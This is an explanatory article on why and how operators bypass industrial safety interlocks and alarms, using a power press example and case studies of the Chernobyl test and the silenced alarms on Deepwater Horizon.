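# Bypassing safety interlocks and alarms under operational pressure in civilian industries

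## Interlocks, alarms and what it means to bypass them

Industrial machines, nuclear reactors, drilling rigs, trains, aircraft and hospital computer systems all have automatic safeguards. A safeguard is any device or function that prevents, stops or warns of a dangerous state without relying on a person to notice it first. The people who run this equipment sometimes disable safeguards on purpose. Some have a supervisor's written approval and a repair plan, while others improvise with a strip of tape. Their reasons range from a late order to a colleague in danger.

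Engineers' terms for bypassing interlocks and alarms vary by industry, and some terms mean different things in different industries. One fairly simple machine is enough to explain most of them.

### A press with three safeguards

A power press in a metalworking shop can serve as an example. A flywheel drives an upper tool down onto a sheet of steel, and the operator loads and unloads each piece by hand through a gate at the front. A brake stops the tool after every stroke. The press has a switch on the gate, a temperature sensor on the brake (a hot brake grips badly, so the tool stops late) and a yellow warning light.

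The gate switch is an interlock, a safeguard that blocks an action until a safe condition holds. While the gate is open, the pedal does nothing. HSE's *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the usual arrangement. The machine cannot move until the guard is closed. After that, either the guard stays locked until the dangerous movement is over, or opening it stops the movement. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a particular stroke would be safe with the gate open.

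The brake sensor triggers a trip, which is an automatic shutdown (on a train, an automatic brake application) when a measured value crosses a limit. If the brake gets too hot, the control system cuts the drive whether or not the operator agrees. Many real presses have another trip, a curtain of light beams in front of the tools. If a hand breaks a beam while the tools are closing, HSE requires the tools to stop before the hand can reach them. They must not move again until the system is back to normal and someone has operated the controls again. After a trip, the operator therefore has to find out why the machine stopped and restart it. A device can be both an interlock and a trip. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, an interlocking guard normally prevents the machine from starting while it is open and also sends a stop command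 if someone opens it mid-stroke.

A trip's limit includes a safety margin, which can make bypassing the trip look harmless. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) sets out the method for reactors. Designers begin with the value that the variable must not pass, allow for measurement error and drift, and choose a set point at which the protective action will still come in time. Suppose the press brake fails at 300 °C, the sensor may read up to 15 degrees low, and the brake heats up by another 20 degrees after the drive cuts out. The set point can then be no higher than 300 − 15 − 20 = 265 °C. The brake still works well at 265, so the shutdown looks needless to the operator. Raising the limit to 275 will usually do no harm, because the brake then fails only if the sensor is reading more than five degrees low.

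The yellow light is an alarm. It comes on at, say, 230 °C, and the press keeps running. An alarm signals a dangerous state and leaves the response to people, who have to notice it, understand it and act on it. exida's *Alarm Management*, a summary by a safety consultancy, explains that the two main standards for process plants define an alarm as a signal that is meant for the operator, indicates something abnormal and calls for a timely response. A lamp that shows only that a pump has stopped in normal operation is not an alarm under this definition, and neither is a signal for a fault that can wait until next week. A nuisance alarm is one that sounds when no response is needed, either because it is false or because everyone concerned already knows about the condition and has accepted it.

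### Bypass, inhibit and override

A bypass is any deliberate act that stops a safeguard from working, whether or not anyone has permitted it. A sensor failure is not a bypass, though knowingly continuing to operate with a broken sensor comes close to one.

Official definitions are often narrower. The IAEA glossary of 2022 describes a bypass as a device that inhibits a circuit or system "deliberately but temporarily", which excludes a bypass that nobody ever removes. ISO uses the word "defeat", mainly for improvised bypasses done by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, keys, string and adhesive tape. IEC 61511, the standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants, is broader. According to The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, it defines bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting together, as ways to prevent all or part of a safety system's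 functions. The broad sense is better for comparing industries because it applies whether or not anyone allowed the bypass or ever ended it.

On the press, the crudest bypass is to take a spare copy of the gate part that the switch detects and fix it permanently to the switch. *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, includes a photograph of a door switch bypassed this way. The control system then receives a constant signal that the gate is closed, even when it is open. The interlock no longer works, and no display reveals the bypass because the false signal starts at the switch itself. The brake trip and the warning light still work, but they protect against a different danger.

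Inhibiting a detector means blocking the alarm or action it would trigger while it keeps measuring. Suppose the brake sensor has been causing false stops, and a fitter inhibits the trip for an afternoon to investigate. The temperature still appears on the panel and the yellow light still comes on at 230 °C, but the press no longer stops automatically, so the operator has to notice the light and stop it. If the fitter inhibits the light as well, the only warning left is the temperature reading, which the operator may not check. For this reason, IEC 61511 calls for bypasses to be installed so that alarms and the manual shutdown button keep working, according to the clauses quoted in Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override*.

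To override a safeguard is to force through one particular action that it blocks or advises against. For example, when a sheet jams, a toolsetter turns a key and holds down a button to raise the tool once with the gate open. The switch still detects the open gate, so the next push on the pedal does nothing. The definition includes "advises against" because some safeguards, such as a warning on a hospital prescribing screen, do not physically block anything.

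Plant engineers distinguish between "inhibit" and "override", but not always consistently. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, defines inhibiting as cutting the signal into the shutdown logic while the operator still gets the alarm, and an override as cutting the signal from the logic to one individual shutdown action. Instrumentation Tools instead defines an inhibit as cutting the signal and an override as replacing it with a chosen value, since a cut signal may leave the logic in an unclear state. By that definition, the spare part on the gate switch would be an override. When a plant's records mention an "override", it is therefore worth finding out what the system could still do afterwards.

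### Four ways in which bypasses differ

Some bypasses are a permitted part of normal operation. When a reactor starts up, one set of trips limits its power to a low level, and the operators have to bypass them to raise the power further. The IAEA guide calls this an operational necessity. The IAEA glossary uses "operational bypass" for bypassing protection that a particular operating mode does not need, and "maintenance bypass" for bypassing equipment under test or repair. Electropedia's *maintenance bypass* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes approval in its definition, with the words "approved action or device".

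Permission usually comes with conditions. As Instrumentation Tools quotes the standard, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures, meaning temporary substitute protections, reduce the risk enough. On the press, a second worker might watch the brake temperature with a hand on the stop button. Every bypass also needs authorisation and a log entry. A bypass that meets these conditions can still be unsafe. A forbidden bypass may also have little to do with the accident that follows it, which is one reason accounts of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster have changed so much.

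A bypass is temporary only if something reliably ends it. At Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory, the *Interlock Bypass Program* requires the person who bypasses an interlock on accelerator equipment and logs it to deal with the entry by its removal date. That person may also change the date before it passes, so the limit depends partly on their discipline. The IAEA guide recommends a stronger limit for reactors. Once the conditions that justified an operational bypass no longer hold, the protection system should automatically remove the bypass, return the plant to a condition that allows it, or start the protective action. On a press, the cheap equivalent is a key switch that springs back when the toolsetter lets go.

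**Visible or hidden.** Jefferson Lab marks a bypassed interlock with a tag, a log entry or both, and the log automatically e-mails the system's owner. The IAEA wants nuclear plants to indicate bypassed safety components in the control room, and to do so automatically for items that staff bypass often. The spare part on the gate switch is unmarked. The day-shift operator who put it there knows to keep clear of the tools, but the night-shift operator has learned that an open gate disables the pedal, and reaches in. This may be the most important of the four distinctions for other people, because a hidden bypass shifts the risk onto somebody who never agreed to it and cannot take precautions against it.

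A bypass can affect one action or a whole protective function. The toolsetter's single stroke with the gate open exposes one person for a second or two, during a movement that person has chosen and is watching. Inhibiting the brake trip removes protection from every stroke until somebody restores it, including strokes nobody has anticipated.

The four distinctions vary independently. On press brakes, the machines that bend sheet metal, the sheet can swing up through the light curtain as it bends, which would stop the machine mid-bend. Some press brakes therefore have a mute function that suspends the curtain for the last part of the stroke. HSE tells inspectors to check that muting starts only when the top tool is 6 mm or less from the workpiece, a gap too narrow for a finger, and that a "Guard off" sign lights up. This bypass is permitted, brief, visible and limited to a small part of the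 cycle. The spare part on the gate switch is the opposite in all four respects. The more awkward cases are mixed, such as an authorised inhibit that the next shift never hears about.

### Where the pressure comes from

Operational pressure is a demand for speed, output or continuity that puts the person at the controls at a disadvantage if they obey a safeguard. This definition concerns the consequences for the operator, which can differ from those for the company. A company may lose far more from one crushed hand than from a hundred late orders, but the operator has to deal with a late order right away.

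Schedule pressure comes from a deadline. If a press trips at four and the lorry leaves at five, the temptation to bypass the interlock grows as five approaches and disappears once the lorry has gone. Output pressure continues from day to day. If opening and closing the gate takes three seconds per piece, a daily run of 1,200 pieces loses an hour every day. One would therefore expect deadlines to lead to hurried, temporary bypasses and output targets to lead to bypasses that stay in place.

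Annoyance at interruptions is a separate source of pressure to bypass safeguards, and it can affect people who are not short of time. A safeguard that keeps stopping work for no good reason irritates people and eventually loses credibility. The IAEA guide lists lost production among the consequences of false trips, along with a loss of confidence in the equipment that may lead operators to disregard valid signals too. Control rooms often let operators "shelve" an alarm, or set it aside temporarily. *Principles for alarm systems design* intends this as a "last resort" for irrelevant nuisance alarms that better filtering has failed to catch. In machine building, DGUV attributes the incentive to defeat protective devices to designs that get in the way of the work, and ISO now devotes a whole clause of its standard to design that minimises the motivation to defeat them. Both treat the annoyance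 as something designers can remove, which is less true of deadlines.

In an emergency, obeying the safeguard can itself cause harm. Under the other pressures, obeying it takes time, money or patience, but a stopped press hurts nobody. If the tools have closed on the operator's hand, however, someone has to drive the tool upwards with the gate open to free it, and the interlock blocks exactly that movement. Obeying the safeguard then prolongs the injury. The interlock is based on the assumption that standing still is safe, which is false in this case and never true for an aircraft in flight. ISO addresses the problem with separate provisions for escape and emergency releases on guards that lock shut.

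The state of mind also differs. A worker who bypasses the gate switch to meet a quota usually accepts that the danger is real and takes the risk. Someone who overrides a safeguard in an emergency believes that it does not fit the situation, and has very little time to check.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of what the public knows about bypassing comes from accident investigations. A good investigation can reconstruct who disabled what, when, and what they believed at the time, in far more detail than any other source. It cannot show how often people do the same thing without harm, since those cases are seldom investigated. German insurers' accident studies, for example, suggested that workers often bypassed machine guards, but *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) explains that there was no reliable estimate of the frequency and that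 the motives were unclear.

So they used two surveys. A general questionnaire, with 940 responses by DGUV's count, asked safety specialists to estimate how common bypassing was. A special questionnaire recorded 202 cases that supervisors had found in workshops, and operators helped explain what they gained from the bypass. The estimates give an idea of scale but are second-hand. The observed cases are good evidence of why people bypass safeguards, but they don't show how often it happens because they include only machines that had been bypassed.

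Experiments can isolate a cause. For instance, a researcher can change the share of false alarms, hold everything else constant and see whether people respond more slowly. However, volunteers in a laboratory have no production quota to meet and do not risk injuring a hand in a press.

Usage records count actions rather than opinions about them, and they cover uneventful days as well as bad ones. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) describes alarm systems that log alarms and events and generate performance figures from the log. Hospital software can similarly store each warning and what the user did next. These records rarely include the reason for an action, and they miss whatever happens outside the system. For example, the press's control computer cannot distinguish a spare part on the gate switch from a closed gate.

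## Permitted bypass, violation and cause: the Chernobyl test

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test on 26 April 1986. The common account of the accident makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the operators bypassed several safety systems to get the test done, that they broke the rules by doing so, and that the bypasses caused the explosion.

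INSAG, a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear safety, has published two different assessments of what caused the Chernobyl accident. At a meeting in Vienna in 1986, Soviet specialists described the accident and mainly blamed the operators. Just afterwards, INSAG spent a week writing the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. It found the Soviet explanation plausible. Six years later, INSAG revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, and gave the reactor's design much more of the blame. The revision drew on two newer Soviet investigations. The more critical one was by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg.

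INSAG explained that its first account was wrong for two reasons. In 1986 it lacked the evidence to judge whether the plant's rules and protection system suited the reactor's design, and the Soviet delegation had not told it about a serious flaw in the control rods.

### The test and the delay

Pumps push water through a reactor's core to carry off the heat. If the station lost its electricity supply, the pumps would have no power until the emergency diesel generators started. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the designers wanted to use that motion to generate electricity for the pumps during the gap. The test was meant to show that the turbine could do this for 40 to 50 seconds. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. The staff now had an improved voltage regulator and planned to try it just before the reactor shut down for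 scheduled maintenance. The Shteynberg commission thought such tests should be done before commercial operation, but the reactor had gone into service in December 1983 without one.

The plan was to lower the reactor's heat output from its full 3,200 megawatts (MW) to between 700 and 1,000 MW, block the emergency cooling system, connect four of the eight main pumps to the turbine and then shut off steam to the turbine. According to INSAG-1, electrical specialists directed the test and thought it would not affect nuclear safety.

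The operators began to reduce power at about one in the morning on 25 April. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power and one of its two turbines was off. The Kiev electricity grid dispatcher then asked the station to postpone the test, and the reactor kept supplying the grid at half power for about nine hours, until 23:10.

At 00:28 on 26 April, while the operators were switching from one automatic power controller to another, the reactor's output collapsed to about 30 MW. They managed to raise it only to 200 MW and decided to run the test at that level. They shut off the turbine's steam at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends the control rods down into the core. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. The operating log entry for 01:24 includes the words "severe shocks".

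### How a shutdown could raise the power

A chain reaction grows when each generation of neutrons is larger than the one before, and dies away when it is smaller. Reactivity is this tendency to grow or shrink, and positive reactivity means rising power. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so lowering them into the core normally reduces reactivity.

In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, blocks of graphite sustain the chain reaction and water flowing through tubes carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boils, reactivity increases, power rises and still more water boils. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal operation at high power, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

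The operators had few control rods in the core because of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reactor's power falls. They had to pull out more and more rods to keep the reactor running, and by the time of the test, almost all of them were near the top.

The rods had a flaw that made this position dangerous. A length of graphite hung under each absorbing section and kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose there while the absorbing section was still entering at the top. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so pushing out the water took about three seconds of the 18-second descent.

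Soviet engineers had discovered this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer's organisation told the other RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but it never imposed the limit.

INSAG concluded in INSAG-7 that lowering the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the explosion, but it did not claim to know what had started the power surge. The pumps were slowing, which reduced the water flow and produced extra steam, and a pump failure or a burst tube could also have set off a similar accident in a reactor in that state. The second Soviet investigation ran three computer models of the rods' descent. The estimated surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, and none of the models reproduced the alarms three seconds after the button was pressed.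 INSAG warned that new information might change the picture again. Any statement about what a particular safeguard would have achieved that night depends on this incomplete reconstruction.

### Jumper wires

Operators at Chernobyl could easily disable certain safety systems, bypass automatic trips and suppress alarms, usually by connecting jumper wires to terminals within reach. The operating procedures permitted this in some circumstances, and a separate document set out when staff should switch particular protections on or off. A jumper wire across a trip therefore did not prove that anyone had broken a rule.

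INSAG thought that this ease had affected attitudes, and that both the people who wrote the procedures and the people who followed them regarded disabling reactor protection "rather lightly". After the accident, RBMK plants adopted a two-key system for bypasses and banned bypassing emergency protection while the reactor is at power. These were early examples of the authorisation controls that many industries now use.

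### The emergency cooling system

The emergency core cooling system supplies water to the core if a broken pipe drains the normal circuit. At 14:00 on 25 April, staff closed its valves by hand so that it could not start by mistake during the test. INSAG-1 classed this as a violation of a safety principle, but accepted that the blocked system had played no part in the events that led to the destruction of the core. At most, the water might have been useful afterwards. The Soviet experts confirmed in Vienna that the test had not required the block.

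By 1992, INSAG had learned that the approved test procedure included blocking the emergency core cooling system and that the plant's rules allowed this with the chief engineer's agreement, which he had given. It withdrew the charge that blocking the system was in itself a violation. The Shteynberg commission maintained the charge, citing operating procedures that required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit had warmed past 100 °C after maintenance. Yet the document on switching protections let the chief engineer turn off the system's automatic start, which the commission considered equivalent to turning off the whole system, so staff could apparently comply with one document while violating another.

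The effect is not disputed. The plant's recorders registered no signal that would have started the emergency cooling. The commission explained that the sensors for a broken pipe were in sealed compartments around the cooling circuit, whereas the tubes burst inside the core. Even a fully ready system would therefore have received no automatic command to start.

The chief engineer's permission still doesn't make the bypass reasonable, because it was permission for a test. When the grid dispatcher postponed the test, staff left the emergency cooling system blocked for more than 11 hours. INSAG-7 argued that this could count as "no violation" only if the long run at half power had been part of the planned test, "which it clearly was not". It took the episode as a sign of "an absence of safety culture", where safety culture means an organisation's shared commitment to putting safety first. For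 about nine of those hours the reactor was supplying the grid with no emergency cooling ready for a burst pipe. No pipe burst during that time, so this risk played no part in the accident.

### The trip on loss of both turbines

The reactor supplied steam to two turbines, and a trip would shut it down if both stopped. One turbine had been off since the previous afternoon, so cutting steam to the other at the start of the test would have set off the trip. The operators bypassed it.

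In 1986, bypassing the reactor trip looked like the fatal step. INSAG-1 put the bypass at 01:23:04, the second the test began, and said the operators did it to keep the reactor running in case they had to repeat the test. It called the bypass a crucial violation and said, "This trip would have saved the reactor." It added that the reactor had tripped at the start of earlier tests without any trouble.

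Later evidence changed the account of when the operators bypassed the trip, what the rules said about it and what effect it probably had. According to the main text of INSAG-7, they bypassed it at 00:43:27, about 40 minutes before the test; the two Soviet investigations put it ten seconds later. The commission connected the bypass with a separate check of the turbine's vibrations, for which the crew had disconnected the second turbine from the grid. The plant's procedures provided for bypassing this trip whenever the turbines were producing less than 100 MW of electricity. INSAG concluded that the procedures required the bypass at such low power, and the commission held that nobody could blame the operators for it.

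The bypassed trip would have sent the rods down just as the emergency button did 36 seconds later, and from much the same positions. INSAG therefore considered that the trip "might well have caused the destruction of the reactor" at the start of the test. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International similarly concluded that the bypass probably only delayed the explosion, by 39 seconds on its count.

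This is a judgement about something that never happened. Water flow fell by 10 to 15 percent during those seconds as the pumps slowed, so the core would have contained slightly less steam at an earlier shutdown. The commission suspected that any use of the emergency shutdown from about 00:30 onwards would have damaged the core, but it asked for further studies to confirm this. There is no longer a basis for claiming that the trip would have saved the reactor. The reactor would probably have exploded anyway, but this has not been established.

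### The steam drum protection

Steam and water leave the core together and separate in large vessels called steam drums. A trip shuts the reactor down if the water level in the drums falls too low. INSAG originally reported that at about 01:19 the operators disabled the trips on drum level and steam pressure so that fluctuations would not stop the test. INSAG described this as another serious violation.

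The later investigations found that the operators had left the level trip on the wrong setting but had not disabled it. The trip had two settings, at 600 and 1,100 millimetres below a reference mark. As the reactor's power came down, the operators should have switched to the stricter setting of 600 millimetres, but they left it at 1,100. That broke the procedure for switching protections, although the trip at the lower level kept working throughout the night. INSAG-7 calls this a technical violation but also says that disabling of the trip "did not occur". The two statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible if operators can violate the procedure for a trip without bypassing it.

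At 00:36 the operators lowered the steam pressure limit from 55 to 50 kilograms per square centimetre, which the procedures allowed. The trip set at this limit would have stopped the turbine, not the reactor.

INSAG considered that disabling the level trip would not have affected the accident. This conclusion is harder to accept fully than the same conclusion about the emergency cooling. The plant's recordings show the water level passing the 600-millimetre mark at 00:34 and several times after that. With the stricter setting, the reactor would presumably have tripped some 50 minutes before it exploded. Whether it would have shut down safely then depends on where the rods were and on whether it was already too late by 00:30, as the commission suspected without confirmation.

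Operators had to change this setting by hand because of how the reactor was designed to respond to some equipment failures. It was supposed to reduce its power partway and keep running. The drum level would then dip to the 600-millimetre mark, and an automatic switch to the stricter setting would have turned the partial reduction into a complete shutdown, so the designers had the operator turn a key when alarms came on. The commission said that engineers could have solved the problem with automatic equipment, and it saw the manual key as a choice to keep the unit producing. If so, pressure to keep the unit running had weakened this safeguard years before anyone planned the test.

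### The limit that no safeguard enforced

One limit the operators breached, the operating reactivity margin, mattered a great deal, and breaching it required no bypass. The margin is the reactivity the core would gain if the operators pulled out every control rod, counted in standard rods. It roughly measures how much absorbing material the rods still have in the core. In steady operation at full power, the procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods. Operating below 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately.

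The margin first fell below 15 rods on the morning of 25 April, when the plant's computer calculated it at 13.2 without counting 12 automatic rods. It recovered during the long wait for the grid dispatcher, then fell again after midnight and was about eight rods just before the test.

Specialists calculated the value of eight after the accident, at another power station, from data on magnetic tape. INSAG-1 had stated that a computer printout had shown the operators this figure, half the permitted minimum, and that they began the test regardless. INSAG now thinks it likely that the operator did not know the margin during the critical part of the test, although he was probably aware that it was shrinking. The computer was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to work out a value, and had become unreliable that night.

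The operators also misunderstood what the limit was for. The procedures presented the margin as a way of keeping power evenly distributed across a very large core. Its more important role was to determine whether the emergency shutdown would work. The commission cited calculations made after the accident, which show how much depended on it:

| Margin, in standard rods | What happens when the rods start to come down |
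|---|---|
| About 30 | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 | Reactivity falls only slightly in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Reactivity is higher than before for the first eight seconds |

Even the legal minimum of 15 equivalent rods was therefore not comfortably safe. INSAG criticised the measure itself, because a count of equivalent rods does not show where the rods are, and rods at the edge of the core have little effect at first.

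The designers had provided neither an alarm nor an automatic shutdown for this limit, although the Soviet authorities told the Vienna meeting that running with too small a margin was the operators' main error. The designers had left a critical protective function to operators who did not know they were performing it. After the accident, the authorities raised the minimum margin to 30 rods and had the current value displayed at the control desk.

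The test was run at 200 MW, although its own plan specified at least 700 MW. INSAG-1 had described long operation below 700 MW as forbidden, but INSAG later found that no such rule had existed, though one should have, and that the claim rested on remarks by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. INSAG still criticised the departure from the plan in some of the harshest language in INSAG-7, writing that "most reprehensibly" the staff had changed the procedure on the spot while the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended. It thought they should have stopped and had the change evaluated. The commission believed that the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but nobody had yet done the studies to test this.

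### Were the operators under pressure?

INSAG's 1986 account gives a motive: "It seems to have been determined that conducting the test was essential." INSAG based this on what it had learned from the Soviet delegation, headed by Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. In this account, the crew kept the reactor running at 200 MW, disabled trips and ignored the reactivity margin because they were determined to finish the test.

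Much of the evidence for that explanation no longer holds. INSAG inferred that the crew was under pressure from what it called "wilful violations", since people who knowingly break one rule after another presumably have a strong reason. But the procedures allowed the turbine trip to be disabled, no operating rule forbade low power, and the crew probably never saw the figure for the reactivity margin. The same inference can't be drawn from permitted steps, which people may take without any special pressure.

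INSAG-1 also attributed the collapse in power at 00:28 to an operator's mistake. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, disputed this and told INSAG that the control system had not been working properly. He had his own plant's conduct to defend, and the evidence is mixed. The commission could not find the cause of the collapse, though elsewhere in its report it faulted the control engineer for reacting too slowly. INSAG noted that recent reports suggested "no operator error as such". Nuclear Engineering International lists Dyatlov's writings, and some by Legasov himself, among the publications that discredited the 1986 version.

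Why the operator pressed the emergency button is also uncertain. In the first account, the shift foreman ordered the shutdown when power was already climbing. The commission could not establish the reason, and found nothing in the readings from before the button was pressed that called for intervention. Those readings are equally consistent with a routine shutdown at the end of the test.

Some evidence still points to operational pressure. The grid's demand for electricity kept the reactor at half power with its emergency cooling blocked. The test had failed in earlier years, and the maintenance shutdown offered a chance to repeat it. When the crew could not reach the planned power, they carried on. The commission attributed this to a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what, which it traced to a system of rewards and penalties that favoured planned output over safety.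 INSAG likewise described a regulator too weak to counter the pressure for production.

These explanations concern Soviet nuclear power in general, and neither rests on an order, threat or bonus connected with this test. There is fairly good evidence that the crew were determined to finish the test, but the evidence that anyone was pressuring them to do so is therefore much weaker.

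## Alarms silenced because most of them are false: Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling an oil well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had inhibited alarms for about a year before the rig exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people. The technician who revealed this said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night, a reason unrelated to any deadline. The practice lasted much longer than the bypasses at Chernobyl, which the operators made for one test on one night.

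Nuisance alarms are sometimes caused by bad equipment, but good equipment also produces mostly false alarms if the danger it is meant to detect is rare enough.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose a gas detector catches 99% of gas releases, the plant has one release in ten years, and the detector gives one false alarm a week. Over ten years it will give 520 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones, so about one alarm in 526 is real (0.99 ÷ 520.99).

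The 99% is the chance that the alarm sounds if there is gas. Someone who hears the alarm needs to know the chance that there is gas if the alarm sounds, which depends mainly on how rare gas is and how often the detector sounds without it. Making the detector catch every release would hardly raise that chance.

A big installation has so many detectors that even good ones can produce frequent false alarms. If each of 52 detectors gives one false alarm a year, the control room gets about one a week. Raising the set points would reduce the number, but it would also delay warnings and might cause some leaks to be missed.

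A better method is to sound the loudest alarm only when two detectors respond together. Two false alarms will overlap only about once in 20 years if each lasts ten minutes and the 52 detectors produce them independently. If each of two detectors near a release has a 99% chance of catching it, both will catch about 98% of releases.

| Version of the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
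| As described | 1 in 526 |
| The detector never misses a release | 1 in 521 |
| One false alarm every ten weeks | 1 in 54 |
| Two detectors must respond together | About 2 in 3 |

The last row overstates how well two detectors would perform. Welding smoke can drift past two neighbouring detectors, so they are not independent, and a small leak may reach only one. Even so, requiring a second detector helps far more than any plausible improvement to a single one.

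### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who studied hearing and warning signals, argued in a 1988 paper, *Why Are People Turning Off Our Alarms?*, that a high rate of false alarms gives people a reason to disable alarms. People exposed to many alarms that need no action respond late, ignore them or switch them off, which safety specialists now often call "alarm fatigue".

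James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested part of this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Students working on a demanding task had to decide whether to respond to alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none. The pattern may not hold for an alarm that is true once in 526 times, but the results give little reason to expect that people would respond to it reliably.

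Matching is also a poor strategy because whether to respond to an alarm should depend on what is at stake as well as on how often the alarm is right. With one real alarm in 526, responding is worthwhile if answering the real one prevents a loss more than 526 times as large as the burden of one response. Glancing at a gas reading takes so little effort that it is nearly always worthwhile, but waking a whole crew is more disruptive and harder to justify.

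The "cry wolf" effect does not appear everywhere. Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for it in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), which analysed 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of missing more of the true ones or responding later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

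The two results are compatible. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves and use the alert as a second check, whereas the students had little else to go on, and a sleeping rig worker has nothing else. Both studies measured whether people responded to an alarm that sounded. Someone who inhibits an alarm makes that decision in advance for everybody, including people who would have responded. Pilots who silence terrain warnings in Alaska and doctors who click past medication alerts face similar odds that an alarm is false, but they mostly decide only for themselves whether to respond.

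### What the crew had inhibited

Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, worked for its owner, Transocean, and testified to a federal panel near New Orleans on 23 July 2010. The fire and gas alarm system had been set to "inhibited" for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). WBUR's report on the hearing, *Worker* (2010), adds that the system was still monitoring for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but with its sounds and lights off. Williams had seen the settings on a computer screen and asked about them in 2009. He told the panel what he had learned: "They did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning".

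That quotation comes from Claims Journal (2010), an insurance news site, which also confused the general alarm with the gas detectors when it said the alarm could have detected the gas. Detectors measure gas and send their readings to a control panel. The general alarm signals everyone on board to go to their emergency stations.

In its defence, Transocean said that the detectors worked and that a person on the bridge, the rig's control room, controlled the general alarm. On this account, the crew had arranged for a person to check for false detector warnings before sounding an alarm that would wake everybody.

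The arrangement is reasonable in principle. There were 126 people on board, and many would have been asleep at any hour because drilling goes on day and night. Broken sleep is a hazard among people who handle heavy machinery. The bridge crew could check a doubtful reading first and wake everyone only if they confirmed a danger.

Accounts differ on how much the crew had silenced. The main official source, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), summarises Williams as saying that an inhibited detector would report gas to the panel but "no alarm would sound". If so, the officer on the bridge had to notice a silent message. John Konrad, a mariner who runs the shipping website gCaptain, thought the press had misunderstood, and wrote in *Critical Alarms* (2010) that the alarms were both monitored and inhibited. gCaptain's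 later critique of the official report, *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, maintained that inhibited detectors worked normally but did not set off the general alarm.

The events of that night fit the second version better, at least for the detectors that mattered. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, and the Coast Guard thought the number of audible and visual alarms had probably overwhelmed the officers there.

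The Coast Guard states in its executive summary that some detectors "were bypassed or inoperable" at the time of the explosions, but formally concludes only that they "may have been". The firmest evidence is an audit for BP seven months earlier, which found two flammable gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The fire and gas panel in the drill shack, the drillers' cabin, also showed several faults and an override. The auditors considered the system inoperable in that state, and the two drillers on duty had not known about its condition. A crew used to faults and overrides will have trouble spotting a new one.

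A piece of pipe-handling equipment may have caused some of the false alarms. In a gCaptain forum discussion, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, an anonymous poster who claimed to have worked on the rig said the equipment set off a gas sensor underneath each time it moved in or out of the drill floor. The poster had also served on another Transocean vessel, the Deepwater Millennium, where the bridge had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded automatically, so the crew usually had no reason to inhibit anything.

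This is one unverified recollection, but the design it describes is clearly better than the one on the Deepwater Horizon, where the alarm stayed silent until somebody acted. With a two-minute timer, an officer can stop a false alarm before it wakes anyone, but the alarm still sounds if the officer is busy, confused or injured.

### The minutes before the explosions

At about 21:50 on 20 April, the officer on watch, whose main job was to keep the rig in position over the well, felt it jolt. Alarms on the bridge panel showed flammable gas on the drill floor and in the shaker house, where machines clean the drilling fluid. A senior colleague turned a video camera towards the drill floor and saw fluid shooting out, but could not tell where it came from. Someone on the drill floor rang to report a "well control situation", and the first explosion followed immediately.

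More gas alarms followed. The senior officer called the shaker house to warn the people there, but nobody answered. Someone in the engine control room called the bridge to ask what was happening, but the officer on watch did not mention the gas. Then a second, more violent explosion cut the rig's power.

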